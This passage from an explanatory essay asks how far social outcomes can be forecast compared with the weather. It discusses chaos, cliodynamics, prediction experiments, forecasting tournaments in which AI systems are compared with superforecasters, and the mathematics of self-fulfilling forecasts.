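The way DeepMind's model learned matters most for the comparison with society. Engineers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms, and it contains no equations of physics. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find subtle patterns in historical records. Physics still enters indirectly, because atmospheric data of this type come largely from merging old measurements with a physics-based model, and each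 new forecast also starts from a merged estimate.

### The same parts in society

With such models, a forecaster can do without equations, given enough consistent records of how the system has behaved. This weakens the argument that society is unpredictable because nobody knows its equations, but forecasters of society are short of consistent records too.

People have certainly tried to write the equations. Richardson himself went on to model arms races, with a rule of the form

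$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

where $x$ is one country's spending on arms and $y$ is its rival's. The constants stand for the country's fear of its rival ($k$), the burden of the cost ($a$) and its standing grievances ($g$). The equation is as tidy as anything in meteorology, but air cannot depart from Newton's laws, whereas an election can change $k$ overnight. The historian's blog post *Fireside Friday* (2021) makes a related objection to borrowing from physics. A law of gases works because one molecule can stand in for another, and people are not interchangeable in this way.

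Without agreed equations, it is hard to tell why a forecast failed. *The problem with predictions* (Lester, 2013) reports a talk by the mathematician David Orrell, who suspects that forecasters blame the butterfly effect for failures that really come from bad models. Orrell included weather forecasters in this, but their record since then is good evidence against it in their case. Economists have no comparable record, so the suspicion is harder for them to rebut.

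Governments count births, deaths and imports fairly well, and phone companies know where most people are. But researchers learn what people believe and intend mainly from infrequent surveys, in which a few thousand people answer a few questions. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, add that researchers often do not know which variables matter in social systems. Meteorologists know that air pressure matters, but someone trying to foresee the effects of the car in 1892 would have had to guess that courtship was worth measuring.

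Gaps in the records can reverse a conclusion. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, describe the retraction of a 2019 study based on Seshat, a large databank of past societies. The study reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Other researchers then showed that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the study had treated missing evidence as evidence of absence. When they used only the observed data, the result reversed. Weather services can fill gaps in their observations with a recent forecast that is nearly right, but researchers have no such forecast of ancient religion to combine with the archaeological evidence.

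The most serious difference may be that forecasters of society have so few comparable cases. Forty-five years of weather records contain more than 16,000 days, each a test of the same physics. Helbing and Balietti point out that there is just one human history. Mass car ownership, for example, has arrived once in each country, and countries copied one another's cars, roads and traffic laws, so a hundred countries provide far fewer than a hundred independent results. A social scientist can still run an ensemble on a computer to see what a model implies, but there are too few real cases to check whether the model is right.

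Even long records lose their value when the behavior they describe changes. CLIPER5 is based on Atlantic storms from 1931 to 2004 and was still a fair benchmark in 2025, but a model of American courtship based on the same years would now be badly out of date. People learn, pass laws, invent things and react to forecasts, so the patterns in old records may stop holding just when a forecaster needs them. A new technology makes this worse because its social consequences are changes in the habits the records describe.

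### Chaotic, or only complex and noisy

None of these differences shows that societies are chaotic, and neither does the fact that societies are complex and nonlinear. (In a nonlinear system, effects are not proportional to causes.) A room with a thermostat is nonlinear, but it returns to its old temperature after someone opens a window for a minute. Complicated systems can also damp out small differences, as a large company does when one employee is ill. Peter Turchin, who founded cliodynamics, the mathematical modelling of history, disagrees. He argues in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics* that human societies are virtually certain to behave chaotically because they are so complex and nonlinear.

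Societies might instead be noisy, meaning that new random events keep pushing them off course. In a chaotic system, a small forecast error keeps doubling at a roughly steady rate. Under the simplest kind of noise, where the effects of independent events add up, the error grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to become twice as large. Better measurements of the present extend the forecast horizon of a chaotic system, at least for a while, but they do little against noise because the events that will matter have not happened yet.

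To tell the two apart, a researcher could look for pairs of moments when a society was in almost the same state, and measure how quickly its later histories diverged. Such pairs are hard to find. If a match has to be within about a tenth of the normal range on every variable, and the variables are independent, the researcher needs roughly $10^d$ records for $d$ variables, which is about a thousand for three variables and ten billion for ten. Lorenz tried this method on the atmosphere in 1969, with five years of data, and found no really close matches. Meteorologists avoided this problem by running nearly identical simulations in models they had good reason to trust, but social scientists have no such models.

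The best evidence for chaos comes from small parts of society. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) names traffic as one of the clearest cases, since cars on a busy road behave much like a fluid and their flow can vary chaotically. Some studies report chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical, because so many variables affect prices that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise. A trader who found a chaotic pattern could also profit from it, and the trading would probably remove it.

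Experiments can at least show whether small differences grow. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website with 48 unknown songs and divided its visitors among eight separate copies. Visitors could see how often earlier visitors to their copy had downloaded each song. All the copies started with no downloads, but different songs became hits in different copies. One song came first in one copy and fortieth in another, though the best songs seldom did very badly and the worst seldom did very well. The experiment shows that when people imitate one another, small early differences can become large later ones, which is the part of chaos that matters most to a forecaster. It does not prove chaos, because each copy had different visitors, which added noise. It remains unknown whether whole societies do the same, and how fast.

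### Why climate is easier to forecast than weather

Even if societies are thoroughly chaotic, their broad patterns might still be predictable, as they are in the climate. Everybody knows that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Climate scientists can likewise forecast that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet without knowing what the weather will be on any day in 2060.

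In a 1975 paper on climate, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. Predictability of the first kind concerns the path a system takes from a known starting point, as in a weather forecast. Predictability of the second kind concerns how the system's long-run statistics respond when something outside it changes, such as the strength of sunlight. A system may be highly predictable in one sense but not in the other.

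The three equations of 1963 illustrate this well. Two runs that start a hair's breadth apart soon disagree about which way the fluid is rolling. But take the average of $Z$ over a long time,

$$\bar{Z} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T Z(t)\,dt$$

and both runs give about 23.5, as does practically any other starting point. If someone turns up the heating, $r$, the average rises in all of them. The error in the starting point, which is fatal to a forecast of the path, hardly affects the average at all.

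Forecasts of hurricane seasons use the same principle. In May 2026 the US weather agency, NOAA, predicted 8–14 named Atlantic storms, 3–6 hurricanes and 1–3 major hurricanes, with 70% confidence in the ranges. The forecast relied on slow influences, above all El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes. According to NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026), it did not show where or when any storm might reach land, which depends on short-lived weather patterns. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reported 10 named storms and one hurricane, which was a major one. The number of hurricanes was below the forecast range, but the middle of each range was closer to the outcome than the long-run average of 14 named storms, seven hurricanes and three major hurricanes.

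Forecasts like these depend on three conditions. The system must have stable averages. The laws that link the outside pressure to those averages must stay the same, so that forecasters can test their models on the past. Forecasters must also know what the outside pressure will be. Even climate scientists have trouble with this last condition, since future emissions depend on what people do, so they give separate projections for high and low emissions.

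People inside a society design a new technology, decide what to use it for and change it when they dislike the results, so it is not an outside pressure on society in the way that extra carbon dioxide is on the climate. Forecasters of society could still follow climate scientists in making conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to cities if most households own a car. They would not need to predict the car's success, but they would still need a stable link between car ownership and the shape of cities.

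### Which averages society has

Society has some stable averages. Turchin, in *human unpredictability is overrated*, notes that the yearly number of suicides in the United States can be predicted with a small margin of error, even though individual suicides are hard to predict. We would expect this when many people act separately. If 40,000 independent events are expected in a year, chance alone will typically move the total by about $\sqrt{40{,}000} = 200$, or half a per cent.

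The word "independent" matters a great deal. Suppose that any two people's choices have a correlation of $\rho$, and that one person's choice typically differs from the mean by $\sigma$. The average over $n$ people then has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

The error shrinks towards zero as the group grows if there is no correlation between people, but with a correlation of only 0.01 it never falls below a tenth of $\sigma$. The average of a million people is then no steadier than the average of a hundred independent ones. People deciding whether to buy a car or join a social network watch what others do, so their choices are correlated. Averaging over many people therefore reduces the error less in forecasts about new technologies than in forecasts about deaths.

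Demography is the strongest case for social averages, partly because populations change slowly. Everyone who will be 30 in 2046 has already been born. Forecasters can count these people, subtract expected deaths, allow for migration and get a useful estimate of the number of 30-year-olds two decades ahead. Future births are harder to forecast. Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020), in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, attribute important differences between projections of world population to uncertainty about future fertility and to rival ways of forecasting it. National forecasts can also be wrong. Many forecasts from the 1990s predicted that Russia's population would shrink substantially, but *The Changing Capabilities of Cohorts of the Elderly in Russia during 1990–2020* reports that in 2016 it was only slightly smaller than in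 1991.

Demographic forecasts are more reliable when they depend on people already alive than when they depend on those people's choices, which technology affects. A demographer who assumed in 1955 that couples would go on having children as before would have missed the effects of the contraceptive pill.

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended what he called pattern prediction, which does not rely on averages. His 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, compared society to a ball game between evenly matched players. An observer who knew the state of every player's attention, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all that, but someone who understands the rules can still say what kinds of play to expect and what will not happen. An economist can predict, for example, that a rent limit well below the market rate will leave more people looking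 for flats than there are flats, without knowing which people will miss out.

Hayek held that pattern predictions are scientific because observations can prove them wrong, although they exclude fewer outcomes than a detailed forecast does. He also thought that statistics was the wrong tool for complex systems, because it treats the parts as interchangeable when what matters is how they are connected. So pattern predictions have to come from a theory. For technology, the most dependable patterns are probably simple economic ones, such as that people travel further when travel becomes cheap and fast. A planner can use that pattern, but it would be hard to predict the drive-in cinema from it, because a theory can only predict patterns in categories it already contains.

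### Turchin and Helbing on the case for social prediction

Turchin thinks that scholars underrate social prediction, and that chaos is no reason to give it up. A chaotic system like Lorenz's stays on its attractor, the set of states it keeps returning to. Individual actions can shift its path, but the path still has peaks and troughs. If a peak of unrest is coming, Turchin argues, people's choices may delay it or make it a little lower, but "there will be a peak in one form or another". Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report that he also replies to critics that the limits of weather forecasting never disqualified the science of fluids.

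Turchin put the idea to the test. In 2010 he forecast that political unrest would probably increase over the following ten years, both in the United States and in western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain the model behind this, which multiplies three pressures:

$$\Psi = \text{MMP} \times \text{EMP} \times \text{SFD}$$

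Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages grow more slowly than the economy, more people live in cities and more are in their twenties. Elite mobilisation potential rises when too many people compete for wealth and high office. State fiscal distress combines the national debt with distrust of government. According to the theory, the slow build-up of pressure is predictable but the trigger probably isn't, as with earthquakes.

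Anti-government demonstrations and riots did become roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. The forecast was bold, since unrest had been declining and anyone who extended the trend would have predicted more calm. But it was also broad, giving a direction and a decade but not the size of the rise or the form it would take. Peaceful demonstrations in the United States turned out to be five times as common as riots, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s.

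The rise also occurred in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. Turchin and Korotayev take the similarity as a sign of how widespread the change was, but a shared cause outside the model, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, could also explain it. The model has no term for technology. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos find that researchers have applied the theory much more often than they have genuinely tested it, and conclude that a single forecast, however accurate, cannot validate a research programme. A meteorologist would want hundreds more forecasts before calculating a skill score.

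In *FuturICT* (2011), the physicist Dirk Helbing proposed building the parts of a weather service that society lacks. A "Planetary Nervous System" would collect live data about economies, societies and the environment, and a "Living Earth Simulator" would simulate what might happen next. Helbing expected the benefits to be worth many times the cost, as with weather forecasts. Often only a few variables matter, and in those cases the simulator could model the aggregate instead of copying every person on Earth. He accepted that strongly connected systems are hard to predict, and hoped to use the simulations mainly to compare policies.

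In 2010 Helbing and Balietti thought global simulation could become possible within 10 to 15 years. That period has passed, and in 2013 the European Commission gave its flagship funding to two other projects, so FuturICT never had the trial its designers wanted. The smaller simulations they cited are more encouraging. One used detailed travel diaries to simulate the daily travel of all 7.5 million inhabitants of Switzerland. This was possible because the roads, the cars and the habit of commuting already existed and could be measured, but a forecaster in 1892 would have had no such data on driving to work.

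## How far ahead social outcomes have been forecast

Meteorologists can plot how the accuracy of their forecasts falls from one day to the next, but nobody has a similar curve for social outcomes. The nearest equivalent is a set of experiments and contests in which people or computers tried to predict hit songs, the spread of social media posts, teenagers' grades, public attitudes and world events. Many of the predictions did little better than a simple benchmark. Better data could have removed some of the error, but some came from variation that no data available at the time could explain.

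### Eight charts from the same songs

When a record company fails to spot a hit, it may have misjudged the song, or the song may have succeeded by accident. It is hard to know which, because each song is released only once. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) therefore ran eight copies of a music website, each with its own download chart. A separate group chose songs without seeing any download counts, which showed what people liked when they could not copy anyone. The experiment had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers.

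To measure how unpredictable a song was, the three researchers compared its share of the downloads in every pair of copies:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{ij} - m_{ik}|$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share of the downloads in copy $j$, and eight copies make 28 pairs. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one copy and 8% in another, that pair of copies adds six percentage points to the sum.

Each copy had different visitors, so the charts would have differed somewhat even if nobody had imitated anyone. To measure this, the researchers randomly split the independent group into two halves and compared them, repeating the process 1,000 times. The halves differed less than the copies with visible counts did. In a second experiment, the researchers made the counts harder to ignore by listing the songs in order of popularity. The differences between copies grew, and the hits took a larger share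 of all downloads. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that a few songs would dominate, but would have found it harder than in the first experiment to predict which ones.

By surveying listeners one at a time, a record company could learn roughly what the independent group revealed and rule out the worst songs. It still could not tell which of the better songs would win, because different songs won in different copies, even though all eight had the same songs, the same starting counts and visitors drawn at random from the same pool. (Laplace's intelligence, knowing every visitor's taste and time of arrival, could have predicted the winners.) Salganik and colleagues suspect that this unpredictability is why professionals so often fail to pick hits. They also suggest why hits look obvious afterwards. People agree more when they can see more of one another's choices, so the winner then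 seems to have been everyone's favourite all along.

### The ceiling for predicting a popular post

Watts and four other researchers later tried to measure this kind of limit. For *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman et al., 2016), they collected 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015, each with a link to one of 100 popular websites. They tried to predict how many times users would repost each post, using only information that existed before it went out. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and made predictions for the last week.

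They measured success by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the actual number of reposts, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted number and $\bar{y}$ the average. This is the skill score again, with squared error as the measure of accuracy and the average as the benchmark. Facts about a post's content gave an $R^2$ below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. When the models also knew how often users had reposted that person's earlier posts, the score rose to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the fullest records. Adding everything else hardly helped.

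The scores might have levelled off because the researchers had reached a limit to what can be predicted, or because they lacked an important variable. To find out how well they could predict with perfect knowledge, they simulated posts spreading like an infection through a network of 7 million users. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of first user and infectiousness (the average number of people to whom each sharer passes the post), so any differences among those 1,000 outcomes had to be due to chance.

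| Simulated posts | What the forecaster knows about infectiousness | Highest possible $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All equally infectious | The exact value | 0.93 |
| Infectiousness varies by 15% | The exact value for each post | 0.60 |
| All equally infectious | An estimate with a typical error of 20% | 0.8 |
| All equally infectious | An estimate with a typical error of 30% | Below 0.6 |

The first two rows show variation that no data could remove. Perfect knowledge helps less in the second row, probably because the more infectious posts can spread very far and their final size depends more on luck. The last two rows add the effect of imperfect knowledge, which a better estimate would remove. Real posts vary and real estimates contain errors, so Martin and colleagues concluded that practical limits lie close to the 0.48 they had reached. Their simulation is far simpler than Twitter, though,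 and they expected a more realistic one to give somewhat different numbers.

Forecasters can predict averages more accurately than single outcomes. An earlier model of Twitter cascades explained only about a third of the variation between posts, but it predicted the average size of groups of posts almost perfectly. Forecasters can also predict a post's final reach much more accurately after seeing how it does at first, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings. Martin and colleagues excluded this method, which they call "peeking", because it doesn't help anyone decide what to make. For technologies, waiting also leads to the problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, because a new machine becomes harder to change as people start to use it.

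### Six years in the lives of 4,242 families

Songs and posts spread by imitation, which may make their popularity unusually hard to predict. A teenager's grades depend more on family and school, which social scientists have studied for decades. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict outcomes such as grades. Its organisers gave 160 teams the records of 4,242 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. Researchers had collected 12,942 variables about each family between the child's birth and age nine.

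The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grades and persistence, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers kept back the rest for scoring.

The best predictions had an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means the typical error was 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everybody, since $\sqrt{1-0.2}$ is about 0.89. A benchmark model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams used many different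 methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

A model with a low score for predicting a rare event can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that the scores for eviction and job loss are hard to compare because only 6% of the families experienced eviction, while 21% had a main carer who lost a job. Suppose a model could separate the tenth of families with a 20% risk of eviction from the rest, whose risk was about 4%. It would be useful to a housing charity, even though its $R^2$ would be only about 0.04.

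The contest was easier than real forecasting in another respect. The teams learned the links between childhood and later life from families whose children had already turned 15. Someone forecasting when the children were nine would have had to assume that those links would still hold six years later.

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades were far from the winning model's prediction. They divided the expected squared error into two parts:

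$$E\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big] = E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat{f}(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is everything in the family's record and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the prediction. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. The second is the model's error in estimating the average outcome for people with a given record. Lundberg and colleagues call the first term irreducible, meaning that no model using the same variables can reduce it, though a better survey sometimes could.

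Lola, for example, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning. The survey did not record this kind of help, and her grades were much better than the model predicted. Hennessey physically fought with her mother, but told the survey that they were "not very close", the lowest answer available. Her record therefore looked like that of a child with a merely distant mother. Better questions might have improved both predictions.

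No question asked at age nine could have revealed what would later happen to Bella or Charles. Bella's father died unexpectedly a few years later. Charles took his online classes in the basement for one term and played video games there. He reported an average grade of 1.75 out of 4, when the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. Forty interviews cannot show how much of the total error came from events like these, but more such events will occur as the gap between the last measurement and the outcome grows.

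Asking more questions also makes a model harder to estimate. A model that uses 1,000 variables and every pair of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. More variables reduce the error from missing information, but they can easily increase the error from estimating the model with limited data, unless researchers also follow many more families.

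### Public attitudes over a year

The social consequences of a technology are mostly changes across a population, so average attitudes are a closer comparison than one teenager's grades, and they ought to be easier to predict. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the psychologist Igor Grossmann and a large group of researchers, publishing as the Forecasting Collaborative, asked social scientists to forecast measures of life satisfaction, political polarisation, ideological preferences, sentiment on social media, and racial and gender bias. Each team received past data and made forecasts for each of the next twelve months. In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Halfway through the year, 120 teams made 546 forecasts in a second round, in which they could use the newest data.

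On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a historical average or a straight-line trend, so their average skill was about zero even within a single year. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The year began in May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, when past trends were a poor guide, but this affected the simple models too.

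Part of this failure was avoidable. The Forecasting Collaborative found that scientists made more accurate forecasts if they had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. The results do not show how much more accurate anyone could have been, because the best possible model may be much better than a simple one.

### Political experts and superforecasters

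Forecasts of events have a longer record. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. Over the next two decades, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

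Their accuracy also fell the further ahead they forecast. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that it had declined towards chance about five years ahead. This is the closest equivalent to a forecast horizon for political events, but it is an average over many kinds of question, and slow changes can stay predictable for longer. Tetlock and colleagues re-examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. They found that specialists had been better than other experts at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

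In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it with thousands of volunteers. Each year it picked out the most accurate 2% or so, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Most kept their lead the following year, which suggests they had not just been lucky. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. The volunteers could read the same news, so better methods could have made up much of the difference.

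How much error remained after that is harder to say. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know at the time, an event has a probability $p$. A forecaster who states a probability $f$ can expect a score of

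$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term is error that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is error from not knowing $p$. If $p$ is 70%, a forecaster who says 90% has an expected squared error of $0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25$, and even a perfect forecaster has one of 0.21. But nobody can observe $p$ for an event that happens only once, so a tournament can show who forecast best but not how close the winner came to the lowest possible expected error.

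### AI systems against the best human forecasters

By late 2026, AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. The best evidence comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which compares a team of ten top forecasters, its "Pros", with a team of the ten best AI systems. Metaculus had both teams answer the same 99 questions in spring 2026 and hid the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems so that they could not copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score in each season, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

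| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gaps in the last two seasons are too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every AI system in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

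A second comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result but is easier to dispute. In October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of 72% would get about the first score, and one who always gave it 68% would get about the second. By July 2026, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically clear.

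Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although they do better in teams. The company also suspects the AI systems of copying prediction-market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had followed the prices it could see almost exactly (a correlation of 0.994). Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. The objection about copying therefore applies to the superforecasters as well as the AI systems.

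Agreement between AI systems and human forecasters is weak evidence that the world itself limits how accurate forecasts can be, because AI systems learn from human writing and read human forecasts. If they clearly outperform the best human forecasters over the next few years, that will show that part of those forecasters' error was avoidable.

AI makes forecasts much cheaper to produce, but a forecast for 2046 still can't be checked until 2046. Researchers cannot simply test today's systems on questions from 2006, because the systems' training data includes what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, warns that models cannot reliably exclude such information from their forecasts. So the new systems have shown skill only over weeks and months, and nobody knows how quickly that skill declines over decades.

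### What a tournament question leaves out

A tournament question has to be precise enough for a judge to settle and close soon enough for someone to learn from the answer. Typical examples from Metaculus are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first three months of 2026, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. In 1900, a tournament's organizers could have asked how many cars New Yorkers would own by Christmas, but probably nobody would have thought to ask what cars would do to courtship. A high score in a tournament is therefore no evidence that a forecaster would have known which questions to ask.

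Forecasters also do well on short-term questions by expecting little to change. Metaculus tells its own AI systems, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sound advice over three months. But if a custom has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, a prediction that it will survive the year will be right 95% of the time, while its chance of surviving twenty years is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Forecasters of AI progress have found that expecting little change can mislead even over a few months when a field is moving quickly.

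People who want to direct a technology mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they adopt one policy and not another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

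Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. It might be accurate only because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Similarly, a forecast that towns with more cars will have emptier trains might be right because people buy cars where the train service is already poor. A town council that restricted cars because of this forecast might not get fuller trains.

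To test causal forecasts, the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as often as they like, so they can observe the whole range of outcomes. They cannot rerun a real society in this way. Forecasts can also change what a society does. For example, a government that hears a forecast of mass unemployment may well do something about it. Forecasting tournaments can usually ignore this effect, since Tesla will not build more cars just because ten forecasters on Metaculus expect it to.

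## Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a central bank, a ministry or a large newspaper publishes a forecast, people react to it, and their reaction can make the forecast come true or stop it from coming true. Ten forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, have no influence over Tesla. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have argued for almost a century about whether anyone can forecast accurately when people react to the forecast.

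### Morgenstern's train and Merton's bank

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast an economy. He reasoned that if a forecast had enough authority and reach, people would change their plans in response, which would change the outcome and make the forecast wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Morgenstern saw this as a basic difference between forecasting society and forecasting nature.

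One of his examples was a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes is on a train to Dover, where Professor Moriarty wants to catch him. If Holmes expects this, he should get off at a station on the way. Moriarty should go to that station if he expects Holmes to get off there, but then Holmes should stay on until Dover, and so on without end. As soon as Holmes learns what Moriarty has predicted, he has a reason to do something else.

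A forecast can also come true because people act on it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that is financially sound in 1932. Factory workers hear a rumour that it cannot pay its depositors, and they queue to withdraw their money. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it, and by the end of the next day the bank really cannot pay. Merton, a sociologist, contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when someone predicts its return.

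Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that starts out false and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He warned that such beliefs are hard to dispel, because believers can point to what happened as proof. For example, many white trade unionists in the United States believed that Black workers were strikebreakers, and kept them out of the unions. This left thousands of Black workers with few jobs except those of strikers, and when they took these jobs, the unionists saw their belief confirmed. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Merton mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

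Morgenstern was right that a published forecast can change the outcome, but the change may bring the outcome closer to the forecast. This raised the possibility that a forecaster could allow for people's reaction to the forecast in advance.

### The 1954 theorem

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published an answer to Morgenstern, and the social scientist Herbert Simon published a similar one. Grunberg and Modigliani called a prediction private if it has no effect on events and public if it can change them. They asked when a public prediction could still come true. They studied prices, and Simon studied elections, but the argument applies equally well to new technologies.

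Let $p$ be a ministry's published forecast of the share of firms that will adopt the technology, as a number between 0 and 1. The response function $R$ gives the share that actually adopt it after hearing the forecast. The forecast comes true if

$$p = R(p)$$

and a forecast with this property is a fixed point. The theorem is that at least one fixed point exists if $R$ is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. To prove it, let $g(p) = R(p) - p$, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, so $g(0) \geq 0$. If the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so $g(1) \leq 0$. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere along the way, and at that point $R(p) = p$.

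Simon's version of the proof needs only a pencil. Draw a square and a diagonal from its bottom left corner to its top right corner. Then try to draw a line from the left side of the square to the right side without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal. It is impossible, and each place where the line meets the diagonal is a forecast that comes true. (For forecasts of several numbers at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.)

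### Three ways firms might respond

The first possibility is that the technology gives firms an advantage over rivals who lack it, so firms that expect many rivals to adopt it are less keen to buy it themselves. If $R(p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$, the fixed point is 0.5, so when the ministry forecasts that half of firms will adopt the technology, half of them do.

The ministry might find this number without knowing the response function. Suppose it makes a similar forecast every year about that year's new equipment, and each time publishes the share it observed the year before. If it first publishes 60%, the outcome is 46%. It publishes 46% the next year, and the outcome is 51.6%. Each error is 40% as large as the one before and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts soon settle close to 50%.

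The same method fails if firms react more strongly. Let $R(p) = 1.25 - 1.5p$, with any result above 1 counted as 1 and any result below 0 counted as 0. The fixed point is still 0.5, but each correction now overshoots by more than the last:

| Year | Forecast if $R(p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$ | Forecast if $R(p) = 1.25 - 1.5p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 46% | 35% |
| 3 | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 49.4% | 16.3% |
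| 5 | 50.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 49.9% | 0% |

From the fifth year on, the forecasts alternate between 100% and 0%. A forecast of 50% would have come true in every year, but the ministry cannot find it by copying last year's result. It could approach 50% by moving its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome each year. The forecast would then go from 60% to 55% to 52.5%, with the error halving each year.

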